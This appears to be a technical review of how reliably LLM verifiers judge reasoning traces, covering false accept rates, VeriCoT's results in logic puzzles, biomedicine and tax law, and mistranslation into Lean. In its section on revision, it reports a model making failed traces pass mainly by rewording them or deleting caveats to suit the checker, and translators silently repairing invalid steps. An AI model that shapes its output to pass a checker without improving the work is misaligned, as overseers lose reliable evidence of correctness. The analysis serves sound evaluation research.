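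Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute the change to the kind of mistake each generator makes. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers, each drawn from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. The verifier detected the contradiction. Strong generators more often miss a case early and reason consistently from there, so their responses contain no obvious error. To test this explanation, the researchers had another model search wrong responses for contradictions, basic mathematical slips and missing answers. These became less common as generators improved.

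*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how well a model's written justification helps a rater judge its answer. Across seven models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose greatly with model size and further training, but the justifications became no more helpful, and sometimes less so, particularly for wrong answers.

The relationship between the generator and the verifier matters as well as their strength. Lu and colleagues found that models that solved problems more accurately were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from others in their family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Verification therefore helped least when a model checked its own work and most when it checked solutions from another family. This may be partly because some models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as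 "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far stronger, so the individual rates are a poor guide to how a verifier in use today would perform. The dependence on the generator is more likely to hold, because Zhou, Xu and colleagues found it again with a verifier of 235 billion parameters, with two verifiers trained for long reasoning, and with two other prompts.

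### Error rates differ between easy and hard problems

In the same study, problem difficulty mainly affected recall. The researchers divided the problems into quarters by the average share of correct responses across all 15 models. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, verifiers wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. The false accept rate had no consistent relationship with difficulty, except that the two long-reasoning verifiers caught more errors on easier problems.

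The likelihood ratio therefore tends to be lower on hard problems, where base accuracy is also low. If the false accept rate were 40% throughout, these figures would give a ratio of 2.5 in the easiest quarter and 1.3 in the hardest. If 20% of a generator's traces on the hardest quarter were correct, only 24% of the accepted ones would be correct.

Many wrongful rejections happen because the verifier solves the problem itself, makes a mistake, and rejects a correct answer that differs from its own. For example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3 when asked for the probability that two bags have the same contents after two people exchange a ball. GPT-4o, as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the response. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

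On multiple-choice questions this habit can make J negative. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks the same wrong one, it rejects every correct trace because none matches its answer, so recall is zero. If wrong traces are split evenly between the two wrong options, the verifier accepts half of them, so J is −0.5 and every accepted trace is wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues give this explanation for verifiers that did worse than chance on their hardest reasoning puzzles. The effect largely disappears with ten options, because a wrong trace is much less likely to match the verifier's wrong choice.

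Sorting a new pool by difficulty doesn't require gold labels. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also tried measuring difficulty by how much a small model's answers vary when it attempts each problem eight times. The score is the entropy of the eight answers, a measure of how spread out they are, divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if all eight agree, 1 if all differ, and 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers. The main results on difficulty held with this measure. However, a problem scores as easy if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Comparing accepted with rejected traces also still requires some gold labels, because it depends on knowing which answers are correct.

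### Errors that pass again and again

Some mistakes from the same generator are also much harder to catch than others. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes how this affects the common precaution of asking a verifier several times and keeping a trace only if it passes every time. If the verdicts were independent, each pass would multiply the odds that a trace is correct by the same likelihood ratio. If half the traces were correct and the verifier accepted every correct trace and 30% of incorrect ones, precision would be 77% after one pass and 99.8% after five.

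A verifier that misses a mistake once will probably miss it again, so its repeated verdicts on the same trace are not independent. With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong trace, Han calculates a precision of 95.3% after five passes. The remaining error rate is about 20 times what it would be if the verdicts were independent. Each pass removes the obvious mistakes, so the ones that the verifier tends to miss make up a larger share of those left. If it never catches some of them, precision stays below 100% however many passes it makes.

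The average false accept rate therefore depends on how many of the generator's mistakes are hard to catch. A verifier that shares training data or a model family with the generator may miss the same errors the generator does. Han cites a test of 14 open models that, on average, missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. He concludes that researchers should measure false accepts on the generator's own wrong answers, because errors planted in correct solutions or taken from another model may be easier to catch. For reinforcement learning, where the generator changes during training, Gupta and Joshi similarly recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

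## What a logic-based verifier measured in law, biomedicine and logic puzzles

Feng and colleagues tested their logic-based verifier, VeriCoT, on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law, and call it "a strong predictor of final answer correctness". Their published figures are enough to calculate its recall and false accept rate in each field. Those rates support the claim for the logic puzzles. On the biomedical questions, accepted traces were correct only slightly more often than rejected ones. The difference was larger on tax law, but it could still be due to chance.

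### How VeriCoT checks a trace

VeriCoT takes the question, any source document and the trace as input. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in these experiments) splits the trace into short steps and translates each one into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. The Z3 solver then tests the formulas.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Does he qualify for a benefit in 2023? The source document grants the benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent. The trace has four steps:

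1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob.
2. He is at most 18 in 2023.
3. Children aged 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify.
4. Charlie therefore qualifies.

VeriCoT keeps a list of established statements, which starts empty. For each reasoning step, the solver tests whether the list contradicts the step, and then whether the list implies it. If the list does neither, the language model looks for premises in the question, the document or common sense that would make the step follow.

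Step 1 cannot yet be derived because the list of premises is empty. The model finds the same facts in the question and adds them as a premise. Step 2 cannot be translated at first because the vocabulary has no terms for a person's age or the current year. A second prompt adds the missing terms, and the model tries again, for up to three rounds. Step 2 then translates to age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. A birth year alone does not imply this, so the model adds the commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.

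Step 3 differs from the document, which sets the limit at 21. The model adds the document's rule as a premise, and the solver confirms that a rule for everyone under 21 also covers everyone aged 18 or younger. Step 4 follows from the statements already on the list, so the trace passes.

The solver removes any proposed premise that contradicts the list, but it can't check whether a premise is true. Feng and colleagues point out that the model could add "the sky is purple", so they include an optional language-model judge. The judge checks that the document supports any premise taken from it and that any commonsense premise is acceptable in context. It is unclear from their main results table whether a trace also had to satisfy the judge to count as accepted.

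A trace fails if any of its steps receives one of three labels:

- **Untranslatable:** the model could not express the step in the supported part of the logic, or kept making syntax errors.
- **Contradiction:** the established statements imply that the step is false.
- **Ungrounded:** the model found no consistent premises from which the step follows.

Ungrounded steps were the most common cause of failure. The failure labels also guide later revisions of the trace, so it matters that they are right. In the Charlie example, Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if step 2 put Charlie's age at "at most 15". The trace would indeed fail, but the correct label would be "ungrounded". The premise about birth years sets only an upper limit, and a ten-year-old is both at most 18 and at most 15, so the formulas do not conflict. A contradiction would require another premise,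 that a person's age is at least the difference in years minus one.

### Three rejected traces with correct answers

Feng and colleagues publish one full example of each kind of failure, and in all three the final answer was correct.

The ungrounded example is a ProofWriter puzzle in which the trace reaches the correct conclusion that the mouse visits the rabbit. The trace also contains a false statement that the mouse eating the tiger is the only case of one animal eating another. The rabbit eats the dog, but the conclusion does not depend on this. VeriCoT was right to reject the trace if the aim is reasoning without false statements, but the rejection counts as a mistake and lowers recall when traces are judged by their final answers.

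Other steps in that trace passed without a real test. One was meant to establish that the mouse is big. Its formula is the conditional statement that if the tiger visits the mouse, and any visit to the mouse makes the mouse big, then the mouse is big. That is true whatever the facts are, so the solver would accept it with no premises. The last step's formula has the same form, so the solver never tested whether the mouse visits the rabbit.

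In the tax example, Alice pays Bob for farm work, and the question is whether a section of the statute on agricultural labor applies. The trace included the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT rejected the trace because it could not translate a statement about what might be the case. When the model deleted the remark, the trace passed. In an earlier step, the model had claimed that the section covers everyone who does agricultural labor. To support this claim, it added a "commonsense" premise with the same formula, so the solver found that the claim followed. The scope of a tax provision is not common sense, but only the judge could have caught the bad premise.

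The question in the biomedical example was whether connexin hemichannels (pores in cell membranes) can be used to deliver drugs. The trace ended with the claim that they can carry various therapeutic molecules. When the model split the trace into steps, it changed "molecules" to "*macromolecules*". The new claim contradicted the premises that the pores admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and that macromolecules are heavier. The contradiction came partly from this rewording, although the trace had mentioned large molecules earlier.

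The revised trace passed, even though it keeps both premises and states that one type of these pores admits macromolecules. Its published formulas are consistent only because none of them asserts that a macromolecule exists, so the solver can satisfy them all in a scenario with no macromolecules.

Other researchers have tried to separate translation errors from reasoning errors. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, translate each step in two ways and compare the results. If an apparent logical error disappears after a small change consistent with the text, their system attributes the error to the translation. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes similar checks, such as translating a formula back into prose, but calls verifying the meaning of a formula "an open challenge".

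*Prove What You Can* (2026) addresses the problem with a more lenient system. The system leaves out any step it cannot translate or prove, without counting the failure against the model, and grades the whole argument as fully, partially or not validated. Under a rule like this, the tax trace would have been partially validated instead of rejected, and a developer could then decide whether that was good enough for training data.

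### The quality of the added premises

Feng and colleagues also had language-model judges score the premises that VeriCoT added.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ (biomedicine) | LegalBench-SARA (tax law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises from the context that the source supports | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| Commonsense premises that are acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| Commonsense premises that the step needs | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

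They take these scores to confirm that the premises are of high quality. That seems fair for a single premise, but most traces need several. The rejected trace about membrane pores used four premises from the context and one from common sense. If mistakes were independent, all five would be sound 54% of the time at the BioASQ rates (0.873⁴ × 0.930). Mistakes probably cluster in some traces, so more traces would be free of them than this estimate implies. Even so, the share of accepted traces with no bad premise could be well below the scores in the table, unless the judge's verdict determines which traces pass.

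Acceptability scores were lowest in tax law, where the judges rejected about one in six commonsense premises. Common sense and legal rules are easy to confuse there, as in the farm-work example.

### Published results

ProofWriter has 400 questions about whether a statement is true or false. BioASQ has 340 biomedical questions, with research paper abstracts as the source documents. LegalBench-SARA has 367 questions on tax law, of which 272 are about whether a statement follows from the statute and 95 have numerical answers.

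Feng and colleagues compared VeriCoT with three alternatives. The first, Explanation-Refiner, is an earlier system that uses a theorem prover to check and repair explanations. They adapted it by treating the steps of the trace as the explanation. The second, a "direct" baseline, classifies and translates each step in one pass. It requires inferences to follow logically, but steps based on documents or common sense need only be consistent with the rest. The third is VeriCoT without its search for premises.

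The column of accepted traces in the next table is calculated by multiplying the published pass rate by the size of the test set. Feng and colleagues reported the other figures.

| Test set and verifier | Accepted traces (approx.) | Pass rate | Precision | VCAR | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ProofWriter** | | | | | |
| Explanation-Refiner | 59 | 14.8% | 83.3% | 12.3% | 75.8% |
| Direct baseline | 40 | 10.0% | 96.1% | 9.5% | 74.8% |
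| VeriCoT without premises | 13 | 3.3% | 100% | 3.3% | 75.8% |
| VeriCoT | 181 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 42.5% | 75.8% |
| **BioASQ** | | | | | |
| Explanation-Refiner | 5 | 1.5% | 80.0% | 1.2% | 81.4% |
| Direct baseline | 20 | 5.9% | 72.2% | 4.2% | 75.7% |
| VeriCoT without premises | 10 | 2.9% | 57.1% | 1.6% | 81.4% |
| VeriCoT | 86 | 25.3% | 84.3% | 21.3% | 81.4% |
| **LegalBench-SARA** | | | | | |
| Explanation-Refiner | 25 | 6.8% | 92.0% | 6.3% | 80.0% |
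| Direct baseline | 18 | 4.8% | 94.1% | 4.5% | 77.7% |
| VeriCoT without premises | 2 | 0.6% | 50.0% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| VeriCoT | 56 | 15.2% | 87.0% | 13.2% | 80.0% |

On every test set, VeriCoT accepted at least twice as many traces as any alternative. This is its clearest advantage, since the other systems rejected so many traces that they would be of little use for collecting training data. VeriCoT's precision was highest only on BioASQ. Explanation-Refiner and the direct baseline both had higher precision on tax law, as did two of the alternatives on ProofWriter.

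However, most of the precision comparisons rest on very few traces. The 100% on ProofWriter comes from 13 correct traces out of 13, a result that a verifier with a true precision of 80% would have a 5% chance of matching. The 50% on tax law comes from about two traces, one right and one wrong. Both numbers are weak evidence of how the version without premises would perform on a larger pool.

The counts are approximate because the percentages do not quite fit the stated test sizes. On BioASQ, for example, a pass rate of 5.9% would be 20 traces out of 340, but no whole number of correct traces out of 20 gives a precision of 72.2%. Feng and colleagues may have left some questions out of some totals. The direct baseline's task accuracy on BioASQ is also almost 6 points lower than the other three verifiers', although all four should be equal if they checked the same traces.

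### Error rates on each test set

Except for precision and base accuracy, the figures in the next table are calculated from rounded published percentages, so small differences between them mean little. The 95% intervals, computed with Wilson's formula for small samples, give the range of true precision reasonably compatible with each result.

| VeriCoT | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench-SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
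| Base accuracy | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Precision | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| 95% interval for precision | 90–97% | 75–90% | 76–94% |
| Correct among rejected traces | 61% | 80% | 79% |
| Recall | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| False accept rate | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Youden's J (percentage points) | 45 | 5 | 7 |

On ProofWriter, VeriCoT's verdict strongly predicted whether a trace's answer was correct. Accepted traces were correct 94% of the time and rejected ones 61%. VeriCoT accepted 181 traces, of which about 170 were correct, while a random selection of the same size would have contained about 137 correct ones. The whole interval for precision lies well above base accuracy, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

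These puzzles suit a logic-based verifier unusually well because their sentences are short, explicit and easy to translate into logic. The correct answer also depends only on logic, so if every step follows from the stated facts, the answer must be right. The 11 or so wrong answers that VeriCoT accepted therefore probably involve a mistranslation, a false premise, or a final step that the solver never properly tested. Differences in difficulty might also explain part of the result, since the puzzles require proofs of different lengths and Feng and colleagues do not break down the results by length.

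The puzzles themselves may also explain the recall of 0.56. Some come from a part of ProofWriter that uses the closed-world assumption, under which any statement that cannot be proved counts as false. An ordinary solver does not make this assumption, so VeriCoT may have rejected correct traces that relied on it.

The BioASQ figures do not support the claim that verification strongly predicts correctness. VeriCoT accepted 26% of the correct traces and 21% of the wrong ones. Of the 86 traces it accepted, 72 or 73 were correct, compared with an expected 70 in a random selection of the same size. The 95% interval for the difference in the share of correct traces between accepted and rejected traces runs from about −5 to +13 points, so the verifier might help a little or not at all. But the data do rule out performance as strong as on ProofWriter, where the likelihood ratio was 5.1. The same ratio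 on BioASQ would have given a precision of about 96%, well above what the interval allows.

One reason may be that biomedical answers depend more on reading the evidence than on deduction. A trace can misread an abstract, state the misreading as a premise and then reason validly from it. Only the judge, not the solver, could catch that error. The pore example suggests that VeriCoT can also reject a correct trace because of how it restated a sentence.

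The tax law result falls between the other two. Traces that VeriCoT accepted were correct 87% of the time and those it rejected 79%, a difference of 8 points with an interval from about −2 to +18. VeriCoT selected about 49 correct traces, while a random selection of the same size would have included 45. The difference could be a real but modest effect, which a larger test might confirm. It could also come from the mix of questions, if VeriCoT accepted relatively few traces on the numerical questions and the generator did worse on those.

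As Feng and colleagues report, precision exceeded task accuracy on all three test sets, but the difference is not necessarily large or reliable. A developer who used VeriCoT to filter the BioASQ traces would discard three quarters of them to raise the share of correct answers from 81% to 84%. Feng and colleagues attribute the benefit of fine-tuning on verified traces to this higher share, but such a small increase is a weak explanation for any benefit in biomedicine.

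The tests used a 2024 model for every translation, and a current model would presumably translate better. That could raise recall considerably, since many rejections seem to be caused more by a step's wording than by its substance. It would not help with questions whose answers depend on facts the solver cannot check.

### What happened when the model revised its traces

Feng and colleagues also had the model use VeriCoT's feedback to revise failed traces. The model received the steps, the formulas, the added premises and the error labels, and wrote a new version for VeriCoT to check. In one variant, the feedback also included the judge's assessment of the premises. The likelihood ratios in the table are again calculated from rounded figures.

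| | Pass rate | Precision | VCAR | Task accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ProofWriter**, before revision | 45.2% | 94.1% | 42.5% | 75.8% | 5.1 |
| After revision | 60.1% | 90.1% | 54.1% | 74.1% | 3.2 |
| After revision, with judge | 60.6% | 90.4% | 54.8% | 73.7% | 3.4 |
| **BioASQ**, before revision | 25.3% | 84.3% | 21.3% | 81.4% | 1.2 |
| After revision | 33.4% | 86.3% | 28.8% | 82.0% | 1.4 |
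| After revision, with judge | 36.9% | 83.8% | 30.9% | 80.5% | 1.3 |
| **LegalBench-SARA**, before revision | 15.2% | 87.0% | 13.2% | 80.0% | 1.7 |
| After revision | 25.2% | 85.5% | 21.6% | 81.4% | 1.3 |
| After revision, with judge | 23.0% | 85.5% | 19.7% | 81.0% | 1.4 |

Feng and colleagues emphasise the average relative rise of 41% in VCAR, but nearly all of it comes from the higher pass rate. Task accuracy changed by about 2 points or less in every case, and it fell on ProofWriter. The model mostly learned to write its answers in a form that VeriCoT accepts, and rarely reached a better answer.

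That has some value if the goal is reasoning that a solver can check. But on two of the three test sets, it made the verdict weaker evidence of whether the answer was correct. On ProofWriter, the false accept rate rose from 0.11 to 0.23. Assuming the traces that had already passed still did, about 78% of the newly accepted traces were correct, compared with 94% of the original ones.

In the tax example, the model made the trace pass by deleting a remark about possible jurisdictional issues, and its answer did not change. A wrong answer could pass in the same way if the model removed the sentence that caused the failure. Filtering out such remarks also makes training data worse in law and medicine, where a good answer often mentions what might be the case. A verifier that cannot translate these remarks is more likely to accept traces without them, so a student model would be trained on fewer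 caveats.

The results after revision also show that precision was unreliable when measured on very few traces. Before revision, the version of VeriCoT without premises accepted only about two tax law traces, and its precision was 50%. After revision it accepted about 59, and 84.2% of them were correct.

### Results from another research group

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used VeriCoT as one of several baselines for their own system in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*. They measured the accuracy of a model's final answers with each method, so their results suggest where VeriCoT's checks are useful but do not give its precision. They repeated each 200-problem test five times.

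| Accuracy with ordinary reasoning → with VeriCoT | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 58.1% → 73.4% | 72.5% → 80.1% | 74.0% → 80.6% |
| PrOntoQA | 86.1% → 88.1% | 96.0% → 95.4% | 94.5% → 96.5% |
| LogicalDeduction | 63.2% → 66.5% | 84.0% → 85.6% | 72.0% → 72.6% |
| FOLIO | 64.5% → 66.0% | 68.0% → 64.4% | 70.5% → 66.2% |

VeriCoT helped all three models on ProofWriter, by 7 to 15 points. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy on ProofWriter fell slightly after revision, but they had excluded questions whose answer is "unknown", which Wang and colleagues kept. Checking whether a conclusion follows should help most on these questions, because a model that guesses "true" or "false" will have a gap in its reasoning.

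On FOLIO, accuracy fell by about 4 points for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. FOLIO also consists of logic problems, but their sentences are long and complicated, and many rely on unstated common sense. This fits Feng and colleagues' own results, where VeriCoT worked best on simple sentences with explicit rules and much less well on ordinary prose.

Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4, with no verifier, answered 87.1% of the ProofWriter questions correctly. If VeriCoT's likelihood ratio were still 5.1 with GPT-5.4 as the generator, its precision would be about 97%, a gain of 10 points instead of 18.

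## Valid reasoning and correct answers come apart

Reasoning that contains a false statement can still reach a correct answer, as the puzzle trace about the mouse and the rabbit showed. The more often this happens, the less reliable answer precision is as a measure of reasoning quality.

### Four properties of a trace

A trace can have or lack each of these properties:

- Its steps follow from the premises and from earlier steps.
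- Its premises are true.
- Its final answer is correct.
- The verifier can express the trace in its own terms and check it.

If the premises are true and every step follows, including the last one, the answer can't be wrong. Most other combinations are possible.

A false premise can lead to a wrong answer through valid steps. In the example of Charlie's benefit, suppose a trace gives the age limit as 16 instead of 21 and concludes that Charlie does not qualify because he was at least 17 in 2023. VeriCoT's solver would accept this argument if the language model supplied the same wrong age limit as a premise.

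Wrong steps can also lead to a right answer by luck. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several ways this happens in mathematics. In the simplest, a problem asks for the absolute value of x, and the trace finds x = −5 when the correct value is 5. In a "miracle step", the trace contains confused working and then states the correct value, x = 1003, without justification.

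Some good arguments cannot be translated into the verifier's logic. A doctor might reason that a patient's cough makes pneumonia likely, that a clear X-ray makes it less likely, and that another test is therefore worthwhile. VeriCoT would probably fail this trace as untranslatable, as it failed the tax trace that included a remark about what "might" be the case.

A verifier can accept a false step if the step is translated into the wrong formula. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took a correct step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5 and made it false by changing a 45 to 51. They gave both versions to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into the language of the proof checker Lean. Kimina declared x as a real number in the correct version but as a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption,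 so the formula for the false step was provable.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. In the term "validity precision", "valid" covers the premises too, so a trace is valid only if it has no bad steps and no false premises.

### Mistranslation into logic

Cornish and colleagues repeated this test on 12,784 steps from solutions that ProcessBench's experts had marked as error-free. A language model altered each step to make it invalid, and a panel of three models judged 97.8% of the altered steps invalid. Eight translators turned both versions of each step into Lean, and another program tried to prove or refute each formula.

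All four translators trained for the task often turned an invalid step into a provable formula, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. Goedel, the best of the four on valid steps, did this most on the three harder collections of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less. The specialised translators probably do it more because developers train them to produce correct Lean. Repairing errors helps when the goal is to prove a theorem, but it prevents a verifier from catching them.

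This kind of test underestimates mistranslation because it misses any formula that has a different meaning from the original but is true when the original is true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the translator swaps two quantifiers, the formula means that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. Lean accepts both the correct version and this one, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same.

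Experts who reviewed translations of students' proofs for *LeanSide* (2026) found that the translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 of those 22 incorrect steps, the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose so that two matrices had incompatible dimensions. Lean would not compile the statement as written, so the system fixed the error. Even a perfect proof checker would have received a corrected statement for about 10% of the incorrect steps. This kind of mistranslation raises the false accept rate, while steps that cannot be translated lower recall.

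Other errors can invalidate a good argument. A translator may give "like" and "likes" different names, as *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) notes, and a solver then treats them as unrelated. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, judging whether a formula is faithful requires knowing what its symbols stand for and which background facts it assumes. The survey adds that the field has no shared, precise definition of the translation task.

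The same problem affects whole proofs. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the correct factors. The Lean check established the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong, and a student model trained on it would learn the wrong factors.

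Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One estimate requires four extra derivatives in the written proof but five in the closest Lean theorem. They argue that the Lean version does not certify the written proof's individual arguments, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

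### Correct answers with invalid traces in synthetic problems

Programs cannot reliably check reasoning in ordinary language, so the clearest measurements come from artificial problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems that records which quantities each answer depends on. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has.

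All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. A correct trace finds 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands, adds 18 and 21 to get 16 organs per manatee, and multiplies by the number of manatees to get the answer, 14.

The checker parses the trace and tests whether it defines every name before using it, whether each step uses exactly the quantities it should depend on, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the trace ends by defining the quantity in the question. It separately compares the final answer with the true one.

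The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths. The last column of the table counts invalid traces that look fine on their own and fail only when the checker compares them with the problem.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Of these, faulty only on comparison with the problem |
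|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 (98.8%) | 20 (0.5%) | 19 (95%) |
| 20 | 3,410 (83.3%) | 256 (7.5%) | 200 (78%) |
| 21 | 3,185 (77.8%) | 397 (12.5%) | 251 (63%) |
| 22 | 2,776 (67.8%) | 595 (21.4%) | 328 (55%) |
| 23 | 2,376 (58.0%) | 750 (31.6%) | 384 (51%) |

Almost all correct answers had valid traces on problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, but this did not hold for longer problems. Training for twice as long barely helped, and 29% of correct answers at 23 operations still had invalid traces.

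At 23 operations, the checker could not parse 352 of the 750 invalid traces, and 14 misused a name. None had an arithmetic error. In 377 of the remaining 384, a step used the wrong quantity. The answer was usually still correct because the wrong quantity or its result equalled the correct one by chance (234 traces) or because a later step multiplied it by zero (119). In 20 traces, a wrong value carried through to the calculation of the answer without changing the answer. One of these got a total of 15 instead of 6, but the answer was nine times the difference between that total and a quantity 5 larger, so the total cancelled out.

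These rescues are probably more common in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics, because coincidences are frequent with only 23 possible values. A zero also often carries through a chain of multiplications, so about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. The models are very small by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their rates to frontier systems. The result is still striking because the models were trained only on valid traces, and training did not reward them for writing anything else.

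The researchers then trained models on deliberately damaged traces. For "swapped" traces, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. For "shuffled" traces, they put the tokens of the opening sentences in random order and left the rest intact. Neither kind of model produced a trace that passed the checker.

| Accuracy by training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
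|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of the shorter problems correctly. When asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three sentences about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. But a model trained without any traces did better at every length, so the swapped traces seem to have added nothing. The model could solve short problems without written steps, and its accuracy on long ones was close to that of always answering 0.

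The shuffled traces still helped. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, accuracy at 15 operations was 75%, compared with 25% for the model with no traces. A trace can therefore help a model reach the answer without being a valid derivation. Much of the help presumably came from the intact sentences, since accuracy fell steadily as the shuffled share grew.

### Mathematics and professional fields

For ordinary mathematics, researchers have to rely on a model to judge the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, started from a common measure called Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem has the correct answer. Their variant, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its reasoning is correct too. If D of G sampled attempts meet both conditions, the estimate is

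CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. When K is 1, this is simply D / G, the share of attempts with both a correct answer and correct reasoning.

Given enough attempts at problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, Qwen2.5-32B matched the Pass@K of a version trained further with reinforcement learning. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The original model had apparently guessed many of its correct answers, which is easier when answers are short and there are many attempts.

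Training on answers did not eliminate flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning and looked at training questions the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. For the median question, about 30% of the correct answers still came with flawed reasoning after 400 training steps. A model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning. The researchers ran it several times per trace and checked some of its rejections by hand, but its mistakes could account for part of the 30%.

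*CausalOPD* covers faults in air-conditioning equipment, respiratory diagnoses and insider-trading cases. Its right-label-wrong-reasoning rate is the share of correct conclusions whose trace contains at least one confirmed error. The rate was 19.1% for students trained to imitate a stronger model's traces and 15.7% for students trained on corrected versions of their own attempts. The paper's own method finds the first wrong step in a student's attempt and trains the student to continue correctly from there, which reduced the rate to 4.4%.

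Strong general models have the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no special training, reached the correct diagnosis in 84.1% of the clinical cases, but the scorer confirmed every step in only 59.9%. At least 29% of its correct diagnoses therefore included a step that the scorer did not confirm. Not all of those steps were wrong, because the scorer could mark a step "unresolved" when the evidence or the available rules were not enough to judge it. An unresolved step fails the strict test but does not count towards the right-label-wrong-reasoning rate.

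Three human raters checked 150 traces in each field and agreed with the automatic judgments on 91–92% of them. Because they disagreed on the other 8–9%, the exact value of a rate as low as 4.4% is uncertain, but the raters' judgments ranked the training methods in the same order.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher error rate. Its formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in traces with correct answers and 52.4% of those in traces with wrong answers. Traces with so many false steps seem unlikely to reach the right answer often, so many of the disproofs probably come from mistranslating steps into formal language.

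### What answer precision implies about validity

Answer precision can give a rough estimate of validity precision. Suppose that accepted traces with valid reasoning always have correct answers, and that accepted traces with invalid reasoning have correct answers with probability g. If v is validity precision, then

answer precision = v + (1 − v) × g

and therefore

v = (answer precision − g) / (1 − g)

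The estimate depends heavily on g, which might be 0.05 if the answer is one of about twenty equally likely options, or 0.5 for pure guessing on a true-or-false question. It can be higher because an invalid trace may contain only one harmless slip. But if valid traces are always correct, g for the whole pool cannot exceed base accuracy, so base accuracy can serve as a pessimistic value for g. The next table applies the formula to VeriCoT's published results.

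| Test set | Answer precision | Validity precision if g = 0.05 | If g = 0.5 | If g = base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 94.1% | 93.8% | 88.2% | 75.6% (g = 0.758) |
| BioASQ | 84.3% | 83.5% | 68.6% | 15.6% (g = 0.814) |
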